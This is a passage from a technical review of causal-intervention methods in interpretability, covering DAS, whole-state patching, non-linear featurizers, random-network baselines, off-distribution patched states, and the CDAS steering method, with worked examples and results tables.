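The maps are better supported than the ranking. For "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", Arora and colleagues had concluded that Pythia-1B moves the information about the negation from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effect along the same path. But the best DAS site remains at "No" until layer 8. In layers 6 to 8, patching the learned direction at "No" moves the output by 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$, while patching the whole state moves it by at most 0.06 times $T$, because the network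 has already passed the information on. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect, so the learned patch works mainly by changing how much later tokens attend to "No".

CausalGym's control task with arbitrary answers also reduces DAS's lead, but it evaluates a method on a whole task, so it can't show that a high score at "No" in layer 6 is mostly excess while a score at another site reflects what the network does.

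### The sentiment direction at 109.8%

The sentiment study used prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Tigges and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction to switch the model between positive and negative continuations. In Pythia-1.4B, patching this direction moved the logit difference by 109.8% of the gap between the two inputs. Patching the directions found by logistic regression and difference of means moved it by 71.1% and 73.9%.

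The training loss was the logit difference itself, so a larger effect always improved the loss. The code behind the published score of 109.8% patches the direction at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state at those positions scores exactly 100%, so the learned direction again seems to move the output more than the whole state does.

However, the training code patches only the adjective, so the loss never rewarded the effect that the published score measures. The original procedure also yields only 22 to 28 test prompts per model, and the published score comes from whichever layer did best. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code in Pythia-1.4B, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. This agrees with the published result but is also compatible with no excess over 100%.

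They repeated the experiment in six other models. The interval included 100% in five of them and was entirely below 100% in the sixth, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pythia-410M scored 198.8%, but its interval started at 91.9%. Without a correction for the small number of prompts, that interval would have been entirely above 100%. The published direction is therefore much weaker evidence of an excess than the results on the 90 tasks.

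### What accuracy can reveal

RAVEL and most of MIB score accuracy. If patching the whole state already gets every test pair right, patching a learned part can't score higher, even when it moves the output more. That larger effect is still there, because the loss has already influenced which direction the patch uses.

When whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, a learned part that moves the output more than the whole state can also have higher accuracy. At the last state before the output, the median accuracy per model was 96–100% for cross-entropy DAS, 93–97% for whole-state patching and 86–94% for the squared error. In about half of the cases where the DAS effect exceeded $T$, DAS was also significantly more accurate than whole-state patching.

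Whole-state patching here reproduces the source run's output exactly, including the model's mistakes. When DAS scores higher, it produces correct answers that the model didn't give on the source input. Higher accuracy than whole-state patching therefore isn't evidence that a patch transfers the model's state more faithfully. A patch trained with squared error, by contrast, gets the size of the effect about right but changes fewer answers than whole-state patching does.

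The typical gap was larger at earlier sites. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 sites. At 8,800 of these, it also had significantly higher accuracy, with medians of 33% for DAS and 16% for whole-state patching. Someone comparing featurizers by accuracy might take such a gap as a sign that one locates the variable better.

For RAVEL, comparing a learned part with the whole state makes sense only on prompts where the attribute should change. On the other prompts, whole-state patching is expected to fail, so a patch that scores higher there may just be more selective.

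### Checking a single site

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check for any learned effect. They apply it to the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" in Qwen2.5-0.5B. At the verb in layer 10, the cross-entropy direction moves the output by an average of 0.86 times $T$ over 100 test pairs. On its own, this result suggests that most of the sentiment passes through the verb at that layer.

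1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone or together with one other region, and report the uncertainty. At the verb, the effect is 0.10 times $T$, with an interval from 0.093 to 0.110.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. The ratio is 8.5, with an interval from 7.8 to 9.3. An interval above 1 means that the learned patch has an excess, which here is about 0.76 times $T$. The excess should not count as additional evidence about the site.
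3. If whole-state patching has no effect clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. This doesn't apply to the verb, where whole-state patching has a small but clear effect.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. At the verb, this reduces the effect from $0.86T$ to $0.09T$, so nearly 90% of it depends on changes in attention. The network sends some information about sentiment through this site, but the DAS score exaggerates how much.

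Other sites in the same sentence give different results:

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 $T$ | 0.54 $T$ | 0.97 | 0.44 $T$ |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 $T$ | 0.10 $T$ | 8.5 | 0.09 $T$ |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 $T$ | about 0 | – | 0.006 $T$ |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 $T$ | 1 $T$ | 2.98 | 2.98 $T$ |

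The effect at "sweet" is no larger than what the network produces there. At the second "I", DAS has a small effect, but there is no sign that the network uses the site, so the third step applies.

A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a method, because the whole-state value may include effects the site produces together with another region. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, so it takes little compute compared with training DAS.

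### Limits of the comparison

The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the patched direction represents the attribute. The mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network would pass it, and the GPT-2 Small direction that they consider faithful would show an excess. An excess is therefore a reason to discount the size of a result, but it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

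The first-order theory works well at the last state before the output, except in Gemma-2, which limits its final logits with a non-linear function. It works less well at earlier sites. At 4,894 of them, DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum, mostly by changing attention. The theory also predicts where attention will matter no better than simple measures such as the size of the change in the state. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on this approximation, since it uses measured effects for both methods.

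Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the last token of each region and combined at most two regions. If the network spreads an attribute over the earlier tokens of a name, or over three words, their reference underestimates what it does. They also studied only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They tested only single directions at earlier sites, and only three tasks on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results there were similar, with an excess at 1,322 of 1,352 sites.

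The rule that effects add up applies to patches on orthogonal subspaces. It need not hold for patches on the parts that a sparse autoencoder or another non-linear featurizer produces, but researchers can still compare those patches with whole-state patching at the same site.

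## Whether a successful map tells us anything

DAS rotates a state, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source run, and rotates the result back. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. It allows any map $\phi$ from states to coordinates that can be undone exactly:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_s) + (1 - m) \odot \phi(h_b)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the coordinates that the patch copies and 0 for the others. If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the usual subspace patch. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, some choice of $\phi$ gives a perfect score for almost any network and any algorithm. In that case, a perfect score gives no information about how the network works.

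### The theorem

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. For transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision, Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that would make the network output it.
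- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task in ordinary runs.

Under these assumptions, each layer has a map with 100% interchange accuracy, meaning that every patch gives the answer the algorithm predicts, as long as the copied values come from runs on other inputs.

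An absurd algorithm for the continent task shows how the proof works. The algorithm stores the first letter of the city's name. If the stored letter matches the city's first letter, it outputs the city's continent, and otherwise it outputs "Africa". The letters always match in ordinary runs, so the algorithm gets every city right. But copying the stored letter from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris makes the counterfactual answer "Africa".

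Suppose the network's state has two numbers. A map that makes this algorithm fit can be built as follows:

1. Give each input its own label, and let $\phi$ put that label in both coordinates. Paris becomes (0.1, 0.1) and Tokyo becomes (0.2, 0.2). There are more real numbers than inputs, so the labels never run out.
2. Copy the first coordinate from Tokyo into Paris. The result is (0.2, 0.1), which no ordinary run produces. This pair identifies both the source and the base, so it determines the algorithm's answer.
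3. Let $\phi^{-1}$ send (0.2, 0.1) to a state that no input produces and from which the network outputs "Africa". At least one state gives this answer, and small changes to that state don't alter the answer, so there are enough unused states for every such pair.

To match the sensible algorithm, which stores the continent, we would choose a state in step 3 that gives "Asia". The map contains every answer, and the network only has to output each one from some state. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

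An unpatched state passes through $\phi$ and back unchanged, so the map can't correct mistakes in ordinary runs, and the network itself has to solve the task. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training could find it from a limited number of examples.

### What flexible maps achieve in practice

Experiments on what training does find compared rotations with reversible residual networks (RevNets), neural networks designed to be exactly invertible. The first used the hierarchical equality task from the original DAS study. Rotations again worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, while RevNets scored close to 100% in all three layers, both for the two equalities together and for the left equality alone. The apparent loss of these variables in later layers therefore depends on allowing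 only rotations.

The most complex RevNet also had an interchange accuracy above 80% for the two equalities when it was applied to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

However, every kind of map scored about 50% for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. The RevNet scored above 99% on its training examples when it had 1,000 of them, but could not get above 55% when it had 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that it probably lacked the capacity for the complicated map the theorem describes.

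In another experiment, the researchers trained the network to use a known algorithm. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. This is logically equivalent to "b and (a or c)", but the two versions have different intermediate variables. When the network used the first version, linear maps at its second layer scored almost 100% for that version and about 75% for the second. When it used the second version, they scored almost 100% for that version and about 65% for the first. When RevNets replaced the linear maps, these differences almost disappeared, so the score no longer showed which algorithm the network used.

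The researchers then studied language models, using four sizes of Pythia and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. They trained each map on a million examples, then patched half the dimensions of the middle layer.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task. But with RevNets, interchange accuracy was 100% at all four sizes before training, when the weights were random. After full training, it fell for the two sizes that didn't learn the task, 31 and 70 million parameters.

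The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training progressed. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

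Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the unpatched model, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that even a linear map may learn some of the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz found something similar at the last state before the output, where DAS often gave more right answers than whole-state patching.

### The dilemma

Restricting maps to rotations keeps the test informative, because the score can then be low. But the restriction assumes that the model stores attributes in linear subspaces. If the model stores an attribute differently, DAS may miss it, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't store it at all. More flexible maps could find the attribute, but they can also score well when the model doesn't store it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

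It is hard to tell from the results whether the assumption is true. In the 410-million-parameter model, the success of linear maps tracked the model's performance and the success of RevNets didn't, so the linear result seems more believable. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Using DAS to argue that models store attributes linearly would also be circular, since DAS only looks for linear subspaces.

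One stricter test requires a map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no RevNet that worked on the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, RevNets still scored perfectly and linear maps scored fairly high.

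This test removes maps that depend on particular names, but it may not remove a map that has learned the task itself. In the equality experiment, the test inputs were new random vectors, yet a RevNet scored above 80% on the untrained network. The RevNet had probably learned to compare vectors and then produce a state that gave the right answer.

Researchers could also limit the complexity of the map. They had a similar debate about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task itself rather than reveal what a state contains. Their proposals included control tasks, reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, and scoring a probe by how briefly it and its errors can be described. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on a solution. Still, their results suggest that complexity is worth reporting, because simpler maps began to work as the model learned the task. A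 score from one of the non-linear featurizers in the 2025 shared task would be easier to interpret alongside the scores of simpler and more complex maps.

A third response is to look for other evidence that models store attributes linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. Researchers had found one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, and a disputed one in a model trained on the board game Othello. The lack of examples in large models is only moderate evidence for linear storage, since researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

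Some apparent counterexamples to subspace patching are evidence only against assuming that the subspace is one-dimensional. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, so no single direction can represent them. But a circle lies in a plane, and a patch on that plane can copy the day.

Linearity may also be only approximate. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that the vectors for a concept in real networks seldom align perfectly, and that their alignment can fall as well as rise during training. A rotation might therefore capture most, but not all, of an attribute.

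A linear map can also succeed without being meaningful, as the parasite features in the residual stream showed. *Parasite Features* still encourages researchers to try more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as they check whether the pathways they find are spurious.

### Comparing with random networks

One check is to repeat the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and it found regions whose activity apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs.

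The paper argues that interpretability research needs a comparable control. Researchers should apply their method to $B$ randomized versions of the network and count how many score at least as high as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on random network $b$. For DAS, the score could be interchange accuracy. Suppose DAS scores 90% on the trained network. If none of 20 random networks reaches 90%, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If two do, it is 3/21, or 0.14. If every random network scores 100%, as in the experiments with RevNets and names, $\hat{p}$ is 1 whatever the trained network scores.

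The paper demonstrates the test on probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random versions only at the middle layers. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in its starting vector and survives random layers. Comparing with random versions therefore measures what the trained layers add, whereas comparing with guessing also counts what was in the input.

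Sutter and colleagues cite the CausalGym study by Arora and colleagues as finding that patching methods also scored above chance on random models. The methods used a single linear direction, so chance is too low a baseline even for the simplest form of DAS. A random-network baseline replaces the trained model but uses the same answers, so it is a different check from CausalGym's control tasks, which change the answers.

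If DAS scores far higher on the trained network than on random ones, its success can't come only from the method's flexibility, the architecture and the information in the input. Training must have contributed something, but that may not be the proposed mechanism. For example, the patch that lets a subject's gender control the verb's number uses directions that the model learned for other purposes. A random network would probably lack those directions, so the patch could pass this comparison and still be spurious.

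Researchers can randomize only part of the network to answer a narrower question. Makelov and colleagues used random weights for one MLP layer to test whether a patch depended on what that layer had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partly trained checkpoints and shuffled labels as baselines. Many of these baselines take little compute for methods that don't require training, but with DAS, researchers have to learn a new subspace for each randomized network.

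### Other subspaces that would also work

Even a score that no random network can match doesn't show that the subspace is the only one that works. High interchange accuracy for one explanation is compatible with high accuracy for a rival, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasizes. The paper illustrates the underlying problem with a network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two places, $A$ and $B$. The output is 1 if either copy is 1:

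$$Y = A \lor B$$

Suppose the base input is 0 and the source input is 1. Patching $A$ alone changes the output to 1, and so does patching $B$ alone. A researcher who tested only such pairs would get 100% at either place and might conclude that the network stores the input in the first place tested. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 0, patching one copy has no effect because the other is still 1. Over all four combinations of base and source, each copy scores 75% and the two together score 100%.

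A richer set of patches can rule out rival explanations, and in this network it leaves only the right one. A preference for simpler explanations doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are equally simple and interchangeable. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which patches would distinguish the rival explanations. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

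Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the result of a successful patch a control handle. Patching the subspace is sufficient to change the behaviour under the tested conditions, but patching other components may do the same, and the model may not need this subspace. To test whether it is necessary, researchers have to remove it and check whether the behaviour disappears. To claim that it is unique, they would have to rule out the alternatives within a defined class, such as all subspaces of a given rank at one site.

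Papers often use wording that suggests more than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Typical examples described patching results with the word "encodes" or as "the circuit" for a behaviour. Because the figure depends on how one interprets such words, it measures ambiguity more than error.

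Even an exact fit doesn't establish how a network's state corresponds to the variables of a high-level model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and a given high-level model are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that perfect agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a further claim about which part of the state corresponds to each one.

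A single subspace has a similar ambiguity inside it. Rotating the columns of $P$ among themselves means replacing $P$ with $PQ$, where $Q$ is a $k \times k$ rotation. The projection stays the same:

$$(PQ)(PQ)^\top = PQQ^\top P^\top = PP^\top$$

Choosing different directions that span the same subspace doesn't change the patched state, the loss or the accuracy. For example, if a plane in the state represents a city's location, its two learned directions might correspond to north and east, or to northeast and northwest. A researcher who labels the first direction "latitude" is therefore adding an interpretation that training didn't determine. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about methods that learn latent variables, where two equally good solutions can divide speech and music differently among their coordinates.

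How much this matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing the right subspace may be enough to steer a model, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual axes. To interpret the axes, researchers need to patch each one separately and use inputs in which one attribute changes without the other. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, no analysis of that data can show which axis corresponds to which attribute.

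## Patched states that the model never produces by itself

When a patch changes the continent of Paris to Asia but leaves its country as France, the model has to continue from a combination that no input describes and that it may never have computed on its own. This can happen whenever a subspace patch joins part of one state to the rest of another.

Suppose two numbers in a state always rise and fall together, so that ordinary runs produce (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) but never (1, 3). If the base state is (1, 1) and the source state is (3, 3), copying only the second number from the source to the base gives (1, 3). Each value is common on its own, but the later layers were never trained on this pair, so they may not handle it sensibly.

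### How common such states are

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call this divergence from the natural distribution and show with simple geometry that it is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius $r$. If a patch takes the first coordinate from a state at the disc's right edge and the second from a state at its top edge, the result is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disc.

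If the states a model produces fill a convex region, patching between them is certain to stay inside that region only when it is a box with sides parallel to the patched coordinates, or to the learned directions in the case of DAS. Every value in one part of the state must then be able to occur with every value in the other. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* gives this as another reason to choose subspaces that share little information. But if two attributes are correlated in the world, as country and continent are, the subspaces that carry them will share information too.

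To measure divergence, Grant and colleagues match each patched state with a natural state that has the values the patch was meant to produce. They then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two sets. This is the average distance the states in one set have to move to coincide with the other set, using whichever pairing $\pi$ makes that distance smallest:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)}\right\rVert$$

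If the natural states are (1, 1) and (3, 3) and the patched states are (1, 3) and (3, 1), the distance is 2. But each coordinate takes the values 1 and 3 in both sets, so checking one coordinate at a time would not reveal the difference.

Grant and colleagues applied this to three methods. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to states in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second passes that model's states through a sparse autoencoder, and the third is Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task. With all three, the resulting states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. Widely used methods can therefore produce unnatural states, but Grant and colleagues stress that producing them doesn't make the methods' findings wrong.

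### When divergence matters

If the later layers use only the sign of the second number, they treat (1, 3) exactly like (1, 1). Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when it lies in the behavioral null space, which contains every change $v$ that leaves the output of the later computation $\psi$ the same for all the states $x$ under study:

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$$

Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. A change may alter the next few layers before its effect disappears, which matters if the claim is about those layers.

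They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs but affects the output after a patch. The dormant pathway described by Makelov and colleagues is one case. Another of their examples uses two numbers that are always equal, in a network that computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

In ordinary runs, the first two numbers cancel and the output is the mean of the other two. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only the second number gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is also −1. The patch reproduces the source's output by changing a number that normally has no net effect. Grant and colleagues, like Makelov and colleagues, consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

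Their main example needs no cancellation. A network has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns a state to class A if the sum of the units is positive. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B state.

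| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class to A, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state.

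Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A states. That gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A states, where the sum is zero and the network doesn't assign the state to class A. They take this failure as confirmation that the patch worked only because of the divergence. But the second patched state, which uses the ordinary unit $u_1$, moves to the same point and fails too. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, so failing this check doesn't prove that a patch used a hidden pathway.

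A hidden pathway can also change the output only in some contexts. Suppose a third class, C, scores $u_3 + c - 1$, where $c$ depends on the context. Class B always scores 0.25, and half of $u_3$ counts towards class A's score, so the first patched state scores 0.25 for A and $c - 0.5$ for C. A wins ties with B, so the patch gives A as intended when $c$ is 0, but it gives C when $c$ is 0.9, which no natural state would do in that context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

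### Training patches to stay close to natural states

They also add a term to the DAS loss that penalizes divergence. Suppose a patch copies the language from Paris into Toronto. The result should resemble the state for a Canadian city where people speak French, so the average state for such cities can serve as a target. Grant and colleagues call this target the counterfactual latent vector, $h_{CL}$. For a patched state $\hat{h}$, the penalty is

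$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

The first term measures the distance to the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is $L_{DAS} + \varepsilon L_{CL}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On Alpaca's price task, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. This required generating extra prompts, because the original data seldom contained an input with exactly the right values.

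Another version applies the penalty only inside the learned subspaces and drops the usual loss on the answers. In a test on a small network that sorted artificial 18-number states into ten classes, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

The penalty seems to have little downside, but it needs natural examples of the intended combination. There are French-speaking cities in Canada, but no city is in both France and Asia, so the penalty has no obvious target for some of the attributes that are hardest to separate. Grant and colleagues add that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out.

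### Distance is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether a patched state's distance from natural states can identify the patches that use hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. They switched the pathways off after a patch to see whether the patch's success depended on them.

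One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" and similar sentences with "she". Liu and Chen compared successful patches that needed a planted pathway with successful patches that didn't. Distance from natural states was a poor warning sign that a patch needed the pathway. In a random pair with one patch of each kind, the one that needed the pathway was further away only 21–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure depended on the model, the type of pathway and which of two distance measures they used. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the output, whereas genuine successes often require a larger change.

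Tanyel and Ayvaz give another reason not to rely on the size of the change. Patching along one direction never changes the state by more than the full difference between the two runs, so a patch can activate a hidden pathway without making an unusually large change.

Examining later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patch with later MLP neurons restricted to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This measure ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82–100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, as in (1, 3), accuracy fell to 39–70% on the three larger models.

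DAS readily used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it with the more detectable kinds present, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways. In GPT-2 Small, they then added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. The share of successes that depended mostly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. That loss of 6 to 11 percentage points seems acceptable. But when they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry gender, nearly all the remaining successes still used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

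### Matching the source run's whole distribution

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* presents Concept DAS (CDAS), a steering method that constrains the model's output instead of the patched state. Steering means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations, for example to make it write about a chosen concept.

CDAS learns one direction $w$ and applies the usual rank-one patch along it. The difference from DAS is in the loss. Let $x_b$ be a prompt without the concept, $x_s$ one with it, and $y$ the response to $x_s$. At each token $k$ of that response, the loss compares the patched model's next-token distribution $p_w$ with the distribution $p$ in the source run:

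$$D^{+} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \text{JS}\Big(p_w(\cdot \mid x_b, y_{<k})\;\Big\|\;p(\cdot \mid x_s, y_{<k})\Big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A second term, $D^{-}$, does the same for the opposite patch, which removes the concept from a prompt that has it. Training minimizes the average of $D^{+} + D^{-}$.

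Unlike cross-entropy, this loss doesn't reward raising a word's probability above its value in the source run. The paper argues that maximizing the probability of chosen text leads to overfitting and unnatural output, because it imposes a preference on the model instead of finding the model's own features. Copying the component along $w$ from real runs is also meant to keep states closer to natural ones and to remove the need to choose a steering strength by hand.

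In the post *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, Bao (2026), the paper's first author, adds that training on only one correct continuation ignores how likely the model itself is to produce each of them. For example, "New York is in the country of" has several correct continuations, such as "the United States" and "America".

The paper compares CDAS with other methods on AxBench, a large benchmark for steering models toward concepts. Higher scores are better.

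| Model size and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | RePS | Language-modeling loss | Difference of means | CDAS, tuned strength | CDAS, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.663 | 0.297 | 0.631 | 0.121 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.606 | 0.568 | 0.178 | 0.608 | 0.127 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.322 | 0.992 | 0.238 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.158 | 0.518 | 0.120 |

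LoReFT is a fine-tuning method built on DAS. RePS trains the model to prefer responses that contain the concept. Another preference method, BiPO, scored at most 0.217.

With a tuned strength, CDAS beats RePS in two of the four settings, once by only 0.002. Prompting the model beats CDAS in all four. The paper cites CDAS's high score at layer 20 of the 9B model to suggest that CDAS benefits more from larger models, but at layer 31 it does worse than RePS. With the strength fixed at 1, CDAS scores below even the difference of means, so on this benchmark it still needs the tuning it was meant to reduce.

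Matching the output doesn't guarantee a natural state either. In the network where two numbers cancel, patching the second number gives the source's output of −1, so a loss that compares outputs would be zero. In language models, this loss keeps the effect at the last state close to the total effect. But earlier in the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 3,720 sites where patching a subspace learned with this loss had a significant effect and patching the whole state didn't. With cross-entropy, there were 4,300 such sites.

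Bao also warns against using CDAS to locate the variables inside a computation. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the source question has options E to H, with F correct. Copying the position of the right option should make the model answer B, the second option in the base question. The source run gives B almost no probability, so matching its distribution trains the patch toward the wrong output. On science questions in Gemma-2-2B, CDAS averaged 42% accuracy for this variable, compared with 76% for DAS and 43% for whole-state patching.

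### Should causal tests avoid unnatural states?

A patch is arguably evidence about a model's ordinary computation only if the model could plausibly be in the patched state. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives some support to this view. In its experiments, moving a state along the curve on which the model arranges the days of the week shifted the output smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Moving the state in a straight line, which leaves the curve, made the output jump between days that aren't adjacent.

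States that the model produces by itself can't alone separate two things that always occur together. Suppose a network receives two numbers that are always equal and outputs the first. At (1, 1) and (3, 3), it behaves exactly like a network that outputs the second. Only an unnatural state such as (1, 3) can distinguish them, because the first network outputs 1 and the other outputs 3.

Researchers have had the same argument about how to measure each input's contribution to a model's prediction. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that methods which respect the natural correlations between inputs can give two correlated inputs similar credit even if the model uses only one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that researchers should average over the overall distribution of the inputs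 they drop, ignoring how those inputs correlate with the ones they keep.

This is a strong argument against rejecting a result just because the patched state is unnatural, but it doesn't show that every success in such a state reflects ordinary computation. The network with cancelling numbers is a counterexample. Patching its first two numbers together gives (3, 3, 1, 1), and the output stays at 1 because those two numbers now form a natural pair with no net effect. Patching correlated parts both separately and together can therefore show whether the effect of patching one part alone depends on breaking up a pair that normally moves together.

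Even patching a whole component combines its new value with a run on a different input, so choosing similar inputs also helps. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect can depend on which of the two runs receives the patch. The difference between the two directions tends to be small when the inputs change the component and the rest of the network only slightly, and it is zero if the later computation is linear. In GPT-2 Small, rankings of attention heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996 for singular and plural sentences, but 0.509 for a version of the Mary and John task with less similar inputs. A small difference doesn't prove that a patch is sound, though, because the difference is also zero in the network with cancelling numbers, which is linear.

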